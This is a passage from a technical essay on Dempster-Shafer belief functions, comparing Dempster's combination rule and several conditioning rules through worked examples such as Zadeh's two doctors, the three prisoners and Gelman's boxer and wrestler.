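We could instead take one distribution from each credal set, multiply the two probabilities of each answer, and rescale. For the two sources that support a, this also gives a lower bound of 0.5, reached when both distributions split their probability equally between a and some other answer b. The result differs from that of Dempster's rule because the adversary picks at a different point. If each source runs to completion, the adversary can pick b whenever that source's draw is the full set. When one source then yields a and the other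 yields b, the answers differ and we discard the run. Dempster's rule intersects the sets before the adversary picks, so a draw of {a} from one source and the full set from the other leaves only a, and the run counts in favour of a.

A program for Dempster's rule therefore has to interrupt each source after the chance event and before the open choice, rather than run both sources to completion and compare their answers. If a model's states are distributions over sets, the masses are already available, and intersecting the two drawn sets is simple. If its states are credal sets, we must first recover the masses by Möbius inversion, which works for the credal set of any belief function.

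For other states, the formula can produce nonsense. Dempster's three-answer example has masses of ½ on each pair and −½ on the full set. Combining this state with itself by Dempster's rule produces no conflict and gives masses of ½ on each single answer, −¼ on each pair and ¼ on the full set. These masses add up to 1, but each answer now has a lower probability of ½, and no distribution can satisfy all three bounds. So Dempster's rule does not extend in this way to all states of the wider models, even though belief functions are among those states. Belief functions pass the test of operations for Dempster's rule only in a model that keeps masses and can intersect sets.

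### Zadeh's two doctors

*On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) describes the rescaling step as controversial. Zadeh had earlier given the standard example against it, in which two doctors examine a patient. The first assigns probability 0.99 to disease *a* and 0.01 to disease *b*. The second assigns 0.99 to disease *c* and 0.01 to disease *b*.

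The doctors' focal sets overlap only when both are {b}, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict is therefore 0.9999. After rescaling, b has mass 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. *DSmT*, which proposes a rival theory of combination, also objects that the result doesn't depend on exactly how little mass the doctors gave b. If both had given it 0.1 instead of 0.01, it would still have mass 1 after rescaling.

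Both inputs are ordinary probability distributions, with no open choice in them, and ordinary probability can give the same answer. Suppose both doctors start by thinking the three diseases equally likely, and their evidence is independent once we know which disease the patient has. We can then apply Bayes's rule by multiplying their probabilities for each disease and rescaling. The products are 0.99 × 0 for a, 0.01 × 0.01 for b and 0 × 0.99 for c, so b has probability 1. The first doctor has ruled out c and the second has ruled out a, so if we trust both completely, b is the only disease left.

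The example therefore shows how much depends on a probability of exactly 0. It is a poor argument that belief functions handle conflict worse than distributions do. It also doesn't count against treating belief functions as a special case of mixed choice, since the mixed models use the same conditioning for chance events.

The usual remedy is "discounting", which moves part of each source's mass to the full set to allow for the possibility that the source is unreliable. If we move 0.1 of each doctor's mass, the first has 0.891 on a, 0.009 on b and 0.1 on the full set. The second has the same masses with c in place of a. Combining them gives products of 0.0891 for a, the same for c, 0.0001 + 0.0018 = 0.0019 for b, and 0.01 for the full set. Dividing by their total of about 0.190 gives a and c about 0.47 each and b only 0.01. Disease b gets more mass than a and c together only if we discount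 each doctor by less than about one part in 20,000.

Other rules keep the doctors' numbers but change what happens to the conflict. Smets leaves it on the empty set and does not rescale. Mass there may mean that the true answer is missing from the list, but Smets mostly treats it as a measure of how much the sources contradict each other. Ronald Yager's rule moves the conflict to the full set. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule assumes that at least one source is right, so it moves the product for each contradictory pair of sets to their union. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares these rules for doctors who give 0.9 and 0.1. The results with Zadeh's original numbers are as follows.

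| Method | a | b | c | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Discount by 0.01, then Dempster's rule | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.490 | 0.005 on {a, b, c} |
| Discount by 0.1, then Dempster's rule | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.469 | 0.053 on {a, b, c} |
| Smets's rule | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 on the empty set |
| Yager's rule | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 on {a, b, c} |
| Dubois and Prade's rule | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9801 on {a, c}, 0.0099 each on {a, b} and {b, c} |

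The results of Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule depend on how we group the sources. Suppose one doctor is certain of a and two others are certain of c. If we combine the first two reports, Yager's rule gives the full set and Dubois and Prade's gives {a, c}. Adding the third report then gives c under either rule. But if we first combine the two reports that agree on c and then add the dissenting one, Yager's rule gives the full set and Dubois and Prade's gives {a, c}. Smets's rule doesn't have this problem, because commonality numbers still multiply under it. It also has a natural counterpart in models of programs, which already allow runs that produce no result. Mass on the empty set is the probability that a run leaves the adversary nothing to pick.

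*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting doesn't cure the rule when conflict remains high, and that there is no theoretical way to decide in advance whether to trust the rule's result. *DSmT* similarly objects that a defence by the computer scientist Rolf Haenni solves a modified version of Zadeh's example and leaves the original open. Discounting does change the inputs, but the original inputs together rule out both a and c, and anyone who finds certainty in b absurd presumably doesn't believe that both are impossible. Zadeh and Ralescu would refuse to combine the reports at all. In their model, two sources are columns of a single table, and we can combine them only if some table has the right proportions in each column and no contradictory rows. The doctors' reports fail this condition because at least 98% of the rows in any table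 with the right proportions would pair a with c.

### What independence of evidence means

Dempster's rule assumes that the two draws are independent. This matters because the rule counts the same evidence twice if we enter it twice. Critics have long objected that the published conditions for using the rule are unclear, and Smets, who defends it, concedes that "distinct" evidence is an ill-defined concept.

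Smets gives an example with three witnesses. One colleague combined the reports of witnesses 1 and 2, and another combined those of witnesses 2 and 3. Suppose each witness alone justifies a mass of 0.5 on {a}, with the rest on the full set. The three together justify a mass of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 on {a}. Each colleague reports 0.75, and combining their reports by Dempster's rule gives 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375, because this counts witness 2 twice.

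Kennes proposes a more cautious rule for such cases. It applies to belief functions built by Dempster's rule from simple reports, each of which supports one set to some degree and leaves the rest of its mass on the full set. Dempster's rule combines degrees α and β of support for the same set into α + β − αβ, while the cautious rule takes the larger of the two. For the colleagues, it gives 0.75, which is too low, but it doesn't require us to know which witness they shared. For reports that support the same set, it gives the same result as intersecting the credal sets. Cattaneo, in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, suggests another rule for sources whose independence is in doubt. It uses the least specific result obtainable by linking the sources with the least possible conflict.

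A deeper objection is that evidence about the same question can't be independent in the usual sense. In *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, Timber Kerkvliet and Ronald Meester reject Dempster's rule on this ground. They show that the rule treats the two mass functions as descriptions of two separate, independent phenomena and then conditions on the two having the same outcome. But the sources are supposed to describe one phenomenon. Suppose past tosses show that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a separate study of its shape leads to the same figure. Dempster's rule gives

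$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2}=\frac{9}{13}\approx 0.69$$

for heads. Two studies that agree on 60% should leave us at 60%. The number 9/13 answers a different question, which is how likely two independent tosses of this coin are to have both landed heads if we learn that they matched.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer defends the rule with situations where it is clearly right. Betty says that a tree fell on Shafer's car, and witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90% of the time. Suppose Sally, who is equally reliable, says that no tree fell. Before we compare their statements, the probabilities are 0.81 that both are reliable, 0.09 that only Betty is, 0.09 that only Sally is, and 0.01 that neither is. Their statements contradict each other, so they can't both be reliable. Rescaling the other three probabilities gives 0.47 to each story and 0.05 to neither, almost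 the same as for Zadeh's doctors after a discount of 0.1. Betty's reliability has to be independent of Sally's, which is a separate matter from whether a tree fell.

The coded messages described earlier extend this to more complicated evidence. Suppose chance picks the codes for two such messages independently. To apply Dempster's rule, we decode both messages with every possible pair of codes, rule out the pairs that lead to a contradiction, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Shafer adds that the senders must not choose their messages in a systematically misleading way, which they could do if they knew the codes.

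Shafer also separates two kinds of link between a chance event and the answer. In a "transitory" link, the chance event determines only what this piece of evidence means. Betty's testimony is an example, since other witnesses as reliable as Betty talk about other things. In a "permanent" link, the chance event helps to produce the true answer. Shafer says we should never use Dempster's rule to combine belief functions if more than one of them has a permanent link, because chance can't determine the same answer twice. Both studies of the coin describe the process that will produce the next toss, so Shafer's condition excludes that example. But we can't see this from the masses alone, because two sets of codes could lead to the same masses of 0.6 and 0.4, and then 9/13 would be correct.

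When a program tosses a coin and an adversary then picks from a menu, the coin helps to produce the result, so the link between coin and result is permanent. Shafer would therefore not allow Dempster's rule for two such sources, even though this is the most direct way to read a belief function as mixed choice. A programmer can still simulate the coded messages, as in the program that intersects two menus. There the chance events are the codes, and the open choice represents our ignorance of a truth that was already fixed. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but only the coded-message reading gives a reason to intersect the sets.

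### Working without the rule

Kerkvliet and Meester conclude that the theory needs no rule for merging belief functions on the same question. Their calculus keeps mass functions and has only two basic operations. They model two phenomena as independent by multiplying their masses, so that the pair of sets A and B gets mass m₁(A) m₂(B). They account for learning that an event occurred by intersecting the focal sets with that event and rescaling the masses. This is Dempster conditioning, but they justify it without Dempster's rule.

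They apply the calculus to a crime that either A or B must have committed. We learn that A and the culprit both have a DNA characteristic that occurs in a fraction p of the population. This can happen in two ways. With probability p(1 − p), only A has the characteristic, and the match then proves that A is guilty. With probability p², both have it, and the match gives no evidence about which of them did it. The belief in A's guilt is the first probability divided by the sum of the two, which is 1 − p. A Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities for A and B gets 1/(1 + p). For p = 0.1, the values are 0.90 and about 0.91. The example fits the mixed-choice reading well because chance decides who has the characteristic and an open choice decides who is guilty.

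Kerkvliet and Meester also argue that probability theory has no standard way to merge two distributions on the same space and does not need one. This is true of distributions, but Bayesians combine independent observations by multiplying likelihoods, the probabilities of each observation under each possible answer. Kennes takes up a related distinction, from Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin, between belief functions that represent a state of opinion, which we update, and those that represent a piece of evidence, which we combine with other evidence. The states of a mixed-choice model describe the possible results of a program, so they are closer to states of opinion. That makes it less surprising that their standard operation is sequential composition rather than Dempster's rule.

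### Linking the sources through possible worlds

Mass functions don't record how two sources depend on each other, though this affects the combined mass. Take the two sources that each put 0.5 on {a} and 0.5 on the full set. If independent coins decide whether each source is informative, the combined mass on {a} is 0.75. If a single coin decides for both, it is 0.5. If each source is informative exactly when the other isn't, one of them always establishes a, so the combined mass is 1.

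Assuming that the sources are statistically independent given the true answer doesn't yield Dempster's rule either. *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function* (2017) shows that the assumption and the rule give different results when masses come from rough sets, which bound a category from inside and outside when the data can't separate every case. It adds that most other interpretations of the theory have the same mismatch.

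*A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (Bjorndahl, 2025) proposes a rule that uses more information than Dempster's rule. It starts with a set of possible worlds and a prior probability for each. The meaning of a statement is a set of worlds, and it can differ from world to world. The mass on a set is the probability that this set is the correct meaning, given that the statement is true. To combine two statements, we intersect their meanings within each world. Dempster's rule instead intersects every meaning of the first statement with every meaning of the second, including meanings that belong to different worlds.

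In Bjorndahl's example, a friend looks at a fair coin and says "Heads". The friend reports accurately with probability 0.6, says "Heads" regardless of how the coin landed with probability 0.2, and says "Tails" regardless with probability 0.2. After we hear "Heads", the chance that the coin landed heads is 0.8. The belief in heads is only 0.6, because the statement guarantees heads only if the friend is accurate.

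Suppose we then receive the same statement a second time. Dempster's rule raises the belief in heads to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Bjorndahl's rule leaves it at 0.6, since intersecting a meaning with itself changes nothing. Bjorndahl's rule thus avoids double counting without a separate rule for dependent sources.

The two rules also differ when the sources are independent. Suppose a second friend, with the same three possible habits but independent of the first, also says "Heads". The probability that both say "Heads" is 0.34, with 0.32 from worlds where the coin landed heads and 0.02 from worlds where it landed tails. Of this 0.34, 0.04 comes from worlds where both friends always say "Heads", so their statements don't show how the coin landed. In the other 0.30, at least one friend is accurate. Bjorndahl's rule therefore gives a belief in heads of 0.30/0.34, or about 0.88, compared with 0.84 under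 Dempster's rule. The belief is higher because the friends' agreement is a sign that they are accurate.

But we then need a prior probability for the coin as well as for the friends' habits. Shafer objects to the same requirement in an earlier model by Enrique Ruspini, which also puts the truth and the witnesses' statements into one probability distribution. There may be no evidence for the probability that a tree falls on a car, and Shafer would rather leave it out than make it up. The coin is easier because we know it is fair. In *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010), Shafer restates independence as a set of judgements that one piece of information is irrelevant to another. He grants that it is easy to construct examples where these judgements are unreasonable or clearly wrong, and recommends that users of the theory check their judgements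 systematically.

Bjorndahl's rule would also need a model of mixed choice that keeps more than masses. The model would have to record which chance outcome led to each set, much as indexed valuations do, so that it could intersect sets belonging to the same outcome. Bjorndahl says research on the rule is ongoing.

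## Updating on an observed event

When we learn that the true answer lies in some set, Bayes's rule determines how to revise a single probability distribution. Belief functions have two standard rules, Dempster conditioning and distribution-by-distribution conditioning, which can lead to very different conclusions from the same masses. The first works on the focal sets and the second on the credal set, so which rule a model of mixed choice uses depends on what its states are.

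### Two formulas

Dempster conditioning is the case of Dempster's rule in which a second source puts all its mass on the observed event E. It trims each focal set to the part inside E and divides the remaining masses by Pl(E). With E∖A for the part of E outside A, this gives

$$\mathrm{Pl}_D(A\mid E)=\frac{\mathrm{Pl}(A\cap E)}{\mathrm{Pl}(E)},\qquad \mathrm{Bel}_D(A\mid E)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Pl}(E\setminus A)}{\mathrm{Pl}(E)}.$$

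Suppose we learn that the outcome in the running example is in {b, c}. The focal set {a, b} shrinks to {b} and keeps its mass of 0.7, while {b, c, d} shrinks to {b, c} and keeps its 0.3. The belief in b is now 0.7, and its plausibility is 1.

Distribution-by-distribution conditioning applies Bayes's rule to every distribution in the credal set that gives E positive probability, and takes the lowest and highest results. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, give formulas that avoid the search:

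$$\mathrm{Bel}(A\mid E)=\frac{\mathrm{Bel}(A\cap E)}{\mathrm{Bel}(A\cap E)+\mathrm{Pl}(E\setminus A)},\qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A\mid E)=\frac{\mathrm{Pl}(A\cap E)}{\mathrm{Pl}(A\cap E)+\mathrm{Bel}(E\setminus A)}.$$

The formula for belief comes from supposing that an adversary chooses an answer from each focal set to make A as improbable as possible given E. The adversary picks an answer in E∖A if the set contains one, and otherwise an answer outside E if there is one. The total probability of picking an answer in E∖A is Pl(E∖A). The adversary has to pick an answer in A ∩ E only when the focal set lies wholly inside A ∩ E, and the total mass of such sets is Bel(A ∩ E).

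After we learn {b, c}, the formulas give a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of b. The adversary gets 0 by picking a from {a, b} and c from {b, c, d}, because then all the runs that agree with the evidence end in c. Picking b from both sets gives 1.

Fagin and Halpern prove their result for evidence with positive belief, but {b, c} has belief 0. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, also apply the formulas to evidence E with belief 0, by leaving out the distributions that give E probability 0. The result is always total ignorance among the answers in E that belong to some focal set, because every focal set contains an answer outside E. The adversary can choose one answer in E, pick it whenever the focal set contains it, and otherwise pick an answer outside E, so that E occurs only with the chosen answer.

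Dempster conditioning removes the options outside E from the menu before the adversary picks, whereas distribution-by-distribution conditioning lets the adversary pick from the full menu and then discards the runs that ended outside E. In the running example, an adversary given the menu {a, b} can pick a under the second rule to get the run discarded. If every focal set lies either wholly inside or wholly outside E, the adversary has no influence over whether E occurs, and the two rules agree. Otherwise, the range from Dempster conditioning lies inside the range from distribution-by-distribution conditioning, though the two can coincide for some events.

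### Learning in two steps

Fagin and Halpern also prove that distribution-by-distribution conditioning always yields a belief function when the evidence has positive belief. This is less obvious than for Dempster conditioning, because the new focal sets can be larger than the trimmed ones. In the running example, distribution-by-distribution conditioning on {a, b, c} gives masses of 0.7 on {a, b} and 0.3 on {a, b, c}, while Dempster conditioning puts the 0.3 on {b, c}. In their proof, the new focal sets are unions of a focal set inside the evidence with focal sets that extend outside it, trimmed to fit the evidence. Here {a, b, c} is the union of {a, b} and the trimmed set {b, c}.

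The new belief function may contain less information than the updated set of distributions. Take masses of ⅓ on each of {a}, {b} and {c, d}, and suppose we learn that d is false. Every distribution in the set makes a and b equally probable. The update preserves this equality, and the probability of each now lies between ⅓ and ½. The belief function records these bounds for each, but not the fact that the two probabilities are equal. If we then learn that c is false, the belief function gives a the range ⅖ to ⅗. The set of distributions gives exactly ½, which is also the result of learning both facts at once.

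Fagin and Halpern warn of this loss, which can make the result depend on the order in which events are observed. We avoid it by keeping the whole set. *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) includes the postulate that updating on one event and then another gives the same result as updating on both together. Dempster conditioning also has this property, since Dempster's rule doesn't depend on order.

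### The distributions that fit the evidence best

Dempster conditioning can also be described in terms of distributions. In the running example, {b, c} can have any probability from 0 to 1. It has probability 1 only if the adversary chooses b from {a, b} and either b or c from {b, c, d}. If we keep only the distributions that result from these choices, the probability of b is between 0.7 and 1, the same range that Dempster conditioning gives.

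The same is true for every belief function. The adversary makes E as probable as possible by picking a member of E from every focal set that has one, and these are exactly the picks available from the trimmed focal sets. Dempster conditioning therefore keeps only the distributions that make the evidence most probable and applies Bayes's rule to them. In statistics, "maximum likelihood" means choosing the hypothesis under which the data are most probable. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) define maximum-likelihood updates for sets of distributions and Bayesian updates for non-additive probabilities, and show that the two coincide for decision makers whom both theories describe.

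Fagin and Halpern give a similar description, in which a process produces an answer in E whenever it can, and they call this "somewhat unnatural". An adversary that behaved this way would be odd, because it would have to help the evidence come true before doing any harm, but the behavior is less odd if the masses describe coded messages about a truth that was already fixed. In the running example, learning {b, c} rules out neither code, so it gives no reason to change their chances of 0.7 and 0.3.

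### Three prisoners

A well-known puzzle shows what can go wrong when Dempster conditioning leaves out the other distributions. Adam, Ben and Carl are awaiting execution, and the authorities have picked one of them at random for a pardon. Adam asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. He argues that the answer will reveal nothing about his own chances, because at least one of the other two must die. The guard truthfully names Ben.

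If Ben or Carl has the pardon, the guard has only one name to give. If Adam has it, the guard can name either Ben or Carl, with no stated rule for choosing. A belief function can describe this situation because a chance event is followed by an open choice. It puts mass ⅓ on each of "Ben has the pardon, the guard names Carl", "Carl has the pardon, the guard names Ben", and the set of the two cases in which Adam has it.

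When the guard names Ben, Dempster conditioning discards the case where Ben has the pardon and reduces Adam's set to one case. Two equal masses remain, so Adam's chance of a pardon rises from ⅓ to exactly ½. By symmetry, it also rises to ½ if the guard names Carl.

For distribution-by-distribution conditioning, let δ be the probability that the guard names Ben when Adam has the pardon. After the guard names Ben, Adam's chance is

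$$\frac{\delta/3}{\delta/3+1/3}=\frac{\delta}{1+\delta},$$

which can be anything from 0 to ½, depending on the guard's habit.

| Guard's habit when Adam has the pardon | Adam's chance if the guard names Ben | Adam's chance if the guard names Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Always names Carl (δ = 0) | 0 | ½ |
| Names either with equal probability (δ = ½) | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Always names Ben (δ = 1) | ½ | 0 |

No single value of δ gives ½ in both columns. Dempster conditioning in effect sets δ to 1 when the answer is "Ben" and to 0 when it is "Carl". Gong and Meng call such assumptions "incommensurable" because each is possible alone but they can't both be true.

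A bookmaker could exploit someone who updates this way. Before the guard speaks, a ticket that pays 1 if Adam gets the pardon is worth ⅓ to this person, who would therefore sell it for 0.40. After hearing either name, the same person would value the ticket at ½ and buy it back for 0.45, losing 0.05 whatever happens. Gong and Meng call it "sure loss" when every possible observation moves the probability in the same direction.

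The statistician Persi Diaconis raised the puzzle against Dempster conditioning in a 1978 review of Shafer's book, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later criticized the rule as well. Fagin and Halpern cite Pearl for an example in which it violates the "sure-thing principle", which says that if we would believe A to at least a certain degree whether or not E occurs, we should already believe A to at least that degree. Distribution-by-distribution conditioning obeys the principle because, in any single distribution, the probability of A is an average of its probabilities given E and given not-E, so it can't be lower than both.

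But distribution-by-distribution conditioning also has an awkward result. Adam's chance was exactly ⅓ before the guard answered, and it is somewhere between 0 and ½ after either name. Adam can therefore predict that either answer will make the probability less precise. Gong and Meng add that the two ranges are easy to misread together. The possible pairs of chances form a curve, so most combinations of values from the two ranges are impossible. For example, a chance of 0 after "Ben" requires a chance of ½ after "Carl".

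Even so, the ranges are precise enough for some decisions. Suppose Adam can swap fates with Carl after the guard names Ben. Carl's chance is 1/(1 + δ), which is at least ½, so Adam's is at most ½ and swapping can't hurt. Gong and Meng point out that this is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant does well to switch doors.

### The boxer, the wrestler and the coin

In 2006 the statistician Andrew Gelman published an example that is a problem for both rules. The world's greatest boxer will fight the world's greatest wrestler, and we have no idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both then tells us that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

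The belief function has mass ½ on "heads, and either fighter wins" and ½ on "tails, and either fighter wins". If the witness says that the results match, Dempster conditioning reduces these sets to "heads, boxer" and "tails, wrestler", each with mass ½. The boxer's chance of winning, which could have been anything from 0 to 1, is now exactly ½. It also becomes ½ if the witness says that the results don't match. We therefore know before hearing the report that we will end up at ½, even though neither report seems to be evidence about who wins the fight. Gong and Meng call it "contraction" when every possible observation narrows the range like this.

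Under distribution-by-distribution conditioning, the boxer's range stays at 0 to 1, but the coin's widens from ½. Some distributions in the credal set make nearly all the matches heads, and others make nearly all of them tails, so the chance that the fair coin landed heads is now anything from 0 to 1. The range is the same if the results don't match. This is "dilation", the opposite of contraction, in which every possible observation widens the range.

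In *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again* (2011), a reader, Mike Grosskopf, questions whether learning that the results match has to spoil our inference about the coin. It does, even if we assume that the coin and the fight are independent. Let π be the boxer's chance of winning. The results match with probability ½π + ½(1 − π) = ½, and the probability of a match with heads is ½π. The chance of heads given a match is therefore π, so once we learn that the two answers match, we can't be sure about one and ignorant about the other. For example, if the boxer was certain to win, a match means that the coin landed heads.

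If the fight is independent of the coin toss, a match has probability ½ for every value of π. Keeping only the distributions that make a match most probable then excludes nothing, and the boxer's chance can still be anything from 0 to 1. So the exact ½ from Dempster conditioning depends on distributions in which the fight's outcome always matches the coin. The credal set contains them because it allows the open choice to depend on the toss.

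### What could we have learned?

Gong and Meng compare the two rules with a third, the Geometric rule, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed in 1977. It keeps only the focal sets that lie wholly inside the evidence and rescales their masses. This is equivalent to keeping the distributions that make the evidence least probable. In the prisoners' puzzle, the rule reduces Adam's chance to 0 whichever name the guard gives, so it also leads to sure loss.

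A hypothetical election poll from Gong and Meng shows what each rule does with incomplete data. Pollsters ask voters whether they support Clinton or Trump and whether they are Democrats or Republicans. Of those polled, 40% answer both questions, with 10% giving each combination of answers. Another 20% state only a candidate and 20% state only a party, with each group evenly split. The remaining 20% answer neither question. Clinton's support is therefore between 30% and 70%. Suppose we want to know Clinton's support among Democrats.

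| Rule | Whom it treats as Democrats | Clinton's support |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric rule | The 30% who say they are Democrats | 33% to 67% |
| Dempster conditioning | The 70% who don't say they are Republicans | 29% to 71% |
| Distribution-by-distribution conditioning | Any group that fits the answers | 17% to 83% |

By symmetry, the ranges are the same for Republicans. Dempster conditioning therefore also dilates here, though only slightly. Gong and Meng prove that whenever Dempster conditioning dilates an event, the Geometric rule contracts it, and vice versa. The lowest figure under distribution-by-distribution conditioning comes from counting voters who gave no party as Democrats if they might support Trump and as Republicans if they said Clinton. This assignment is extreme, but the data don't rule it out.

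Distribution-by-distribution conditioning never contracts a range and never leads to sure loss. But if an event's range is already 0 to 1, neither this rule nor the Geometric rule can narrow it, however strong the evidence. Dempster conditioning can narrow such a range, but it can also lead to sure loss. Gong and Meng argue that sure loss is unacceptable if the bounds are betting prices, while dilation then only makes a person decline more bets. If the bounds are meant as estimates of an unknown probability, dilation is the greater worry.

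They conclude that no rule can be right for every problem, because each one fills a gap in the model with its own assumption about how the evidence reached us. Following Shafer, they say that a user needs a "protocol" specifying what we could have learned as well as what we did learn. The witness to the fight might mean that the two results happened to match. The witness could then also have reported a mismatch, and distribution-by-distribution conditioning is appropriate. Or the witness might know that the coin decides the fight, which justifies giving the boxer a probability of exactly ½. A mismatch was then never possible, and the report changes the model itself instead of selecting some of its outcomes. Authors in this field call the first kind of update "focusing" and the second "revision".

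This answers the complaint about the boxer better than the one about the prisoners. The guard could have named either man, so Adam can get ½ from the answer "Ben" only if he has reason to think that the guard names Ben whenever possible, and the story gives no such reason.

### A compromise between the rules

In *Comment*, Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021) reply to Gong and Meng by describing all three rules as Bayes's rule applied to different parts of the credal set. Distribution-by-distribution conditioning uses the whole set. Dempster conditioning uses only the distributions that give the evidence its highest possible probability, and the Geometric rule uses only those that give it its lowest. Gong and Meng had accused distribution-by-distribution conditioning of "overfitting" because the distribution that produces its extreme values changes with the evidence. Augustin and Schollmeyer think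 the charge fits the other two rules well, since they discard the rest of the set.

Their description suggests a compromise, which they credit to earlier work by Cattaneo. We choose a number α between 0 and 1, keep the distributions that give the evidence at least α times its highest possible probability, and condition each on the evidence. With α = 0 this is distribution-by-distribution conditioning, and with α = 1 it is Dempster conditioning.

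| α | b, after learning {b, c} | Adam's pardon, after "Ben" | Boxer's win, after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to ½ | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to ½ | 0 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 to 1 | ⅓ to ½ | ⅓ to ⅔ |
| 1 | 0.7 to 1 | exactly ½ | exactly ½ |

In the last column, the chance that the coin landed heads has the same range. At α = 0.75 we learn something about the fight and lose some precision about the coin. In the prisoners' puzzle, any α above 0.75 makes Adam's lowest chance greater than ⅓ after either name, so sure loss occurs again. Augustin and Schollmeyer concede that these intermediate rules are not coherent under the standard theory of betting with lower and upper probabilities. There also seems to be no general way to choose α. *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019) develops another framework that includes both main rules as special cases. In it, people keep the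 conditional beliefs they are more confident in and give up only those they are less confident in.

### Keeping the value at stake elsewhere

Distribution-by-distribution conditioning protects people from a bookmaker, but it can still make them abandon a good plan. Suppose that after the guard speaks, Adam's lawyer can take either 0.2 for certain or a ticket that pays 1 if Adam gets the pardon. Whichever prisoner the guard names, the ticket's worst-case value is then 0, so the lawyer takes the 0.2. Before the guard speaks, however, a plan to take the ticket whatever the guard says is worth exactly ⅓, while a plan to take the 0.2 is worth only 0.2. The lawyer can therefore foresee abandoning the plan that is better at the outset.

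Infra-Bayesianism, a recent theory of learning and decision-making that judges actions by their worst-case value, has an update rule designed to prevent this. The rule keeps track of the payoff that a person would have received if the observed event had not occurred. Let all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let V(f; g) be the worst-case value, before any observation, of receiving f if E occurs and g if it doesn't. The updated value of f is

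$$\frac{V(f;g)-V(0;g)}{V(1;g)-V(0;g)}.$$

The subtraction and division give a guaranteed payoff of 0 the value 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 the value 1. They don't change the ranking of the options, so the option that was best in combination with g before the update is still best after it.

Suppose the guard names Ben, and the lawyer would have taken the ticket if the guard had named Carl. Taking the ticket now completes the plan that is worth ⅓. Taking the 0.2 gives a plan worth only 0.4/3, or about 0.13, because in the worst case it pays 0.2 if Adam or Carl has the pardon and nothing if Ben has it. Here V(0; g) is 0 and V(1; g) is ⅔, so the updated values are ½ for the ticket and 0.2 for the certain payment, and the lawyer takes the ticket as planned.

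Two of the earlier rules are special cases of this formula. If every outcome outside E has payoff 1, the adversary stays in E whenever the menu allows it, and the formula becomes Dempster conditioning. If every outcome outside E has payoff 0, the adversary leaves E whenever possible, so only focal sets inside E contribute and the formula becomes the Geometric rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already studied updates that fix a payoff for the event that didn't happen. According to Wang (2003), they showed that if a person evaluates payoffs by a Choquet integral both before and after the update, that payoff must be either the best or the worst possible.

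With other payoffs outside E, the update can produce a state that no set of distributions describes. In the running example, let a pay 0.5 and d pay 1, and suppose we learn {b, c}. If b and c both pay 1, V is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, because the adversary picks a from {a, b}. If they both pay 0.5, V is 0.5. Since V(0; g) is 0, updating divides both values by 0.65, giving 1 and about 0.77. Halving the payoff therefore reduces its value by less than half, whereas under any lower expectation the value would halve. To represent such states, infra-Bayesianism uses larger states, whose members combine a distribution, a weight and a constant that accounts for the value from outside the observed event.

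The term "belief function" also means something different in that theory, where it refers to a function that assigns one of these larger sets to each policy (a plan for how to act). Such a function has no masses on sets of answers, and results about Dempster-Shafer belief functions don't apply to it.

### Updates in a model of mixed choice

A model whose states are sets of distributions already supports conditioning each distribution separately. The language noDice, for example, does this when it discards runs that contradict an observation. If we start from the credal set of a belief function, the lowest updated probability of every event equals the value given by Fagin and Halpern's rule.

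They may disagree about payoffs, however, because the updated set can be smaller than the credal set of the updated belief function. In the example with masses of ⅓ on {a}, {b} and {c, d}, let a, b and c have payoffs of 2, 0 and 1. After we learn that d is false, a and b are still equally probable in every updated distribution, so the expected payoff is always 1. The Choquet integral for the updated belief function gives ⅚. A model that keeps the set of distributions is more accurate here, but its state is no longer the credal set of a belief function.

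A model whose states are probability distributions over menus can apply Dempster conditioning directly, by removing from each menu the outcomes that the evidence rules out. A model that keeps only sets of distributions needs an extra operation, which selects the distributions that make the evidence most probable. For a belief function, this gives the same answer as the ratio Pl(A ∩ E)/Pl(E), but for other states the two can differ. For example, if an adversary chooses whether two fair coins will land the same or different, the probability of at least one head is ½ under "same" and 1 under "different". If we then learn that at least one coin shows heads, the selection rule keeps only "different", so two heads have probability 0. The ratio of highest probabilities is ½ divided by 1, which allows two heads a probability of up to ½. Extending Dempster conditioning to all mixed-choice states therefore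 requires a choice between the selection rule and the ratio.

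## A case that composes: normal noise with unknown directions

Composing belief functions in sequence does not always give another belief function, but some narrower families are closed under sequential composition. In one of them, all the randomness comes from normal distributions, and every nondeterministic choice ranges over an entire line, plane or higher-dimensional space. Both sequential composition and Dempster's rule then reduce to matrix arithmetic.

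### Parallel focal sets

Suppose an object has an unknown position (x, y) in a plane. A sensor reports that x is 2, with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and doesn't measure y. Each possible value of the error leaves a vertical line of possible positions, and these lines are the focal sets. A normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1 describes which line contains the object, but we know nothing about where on the line it is.

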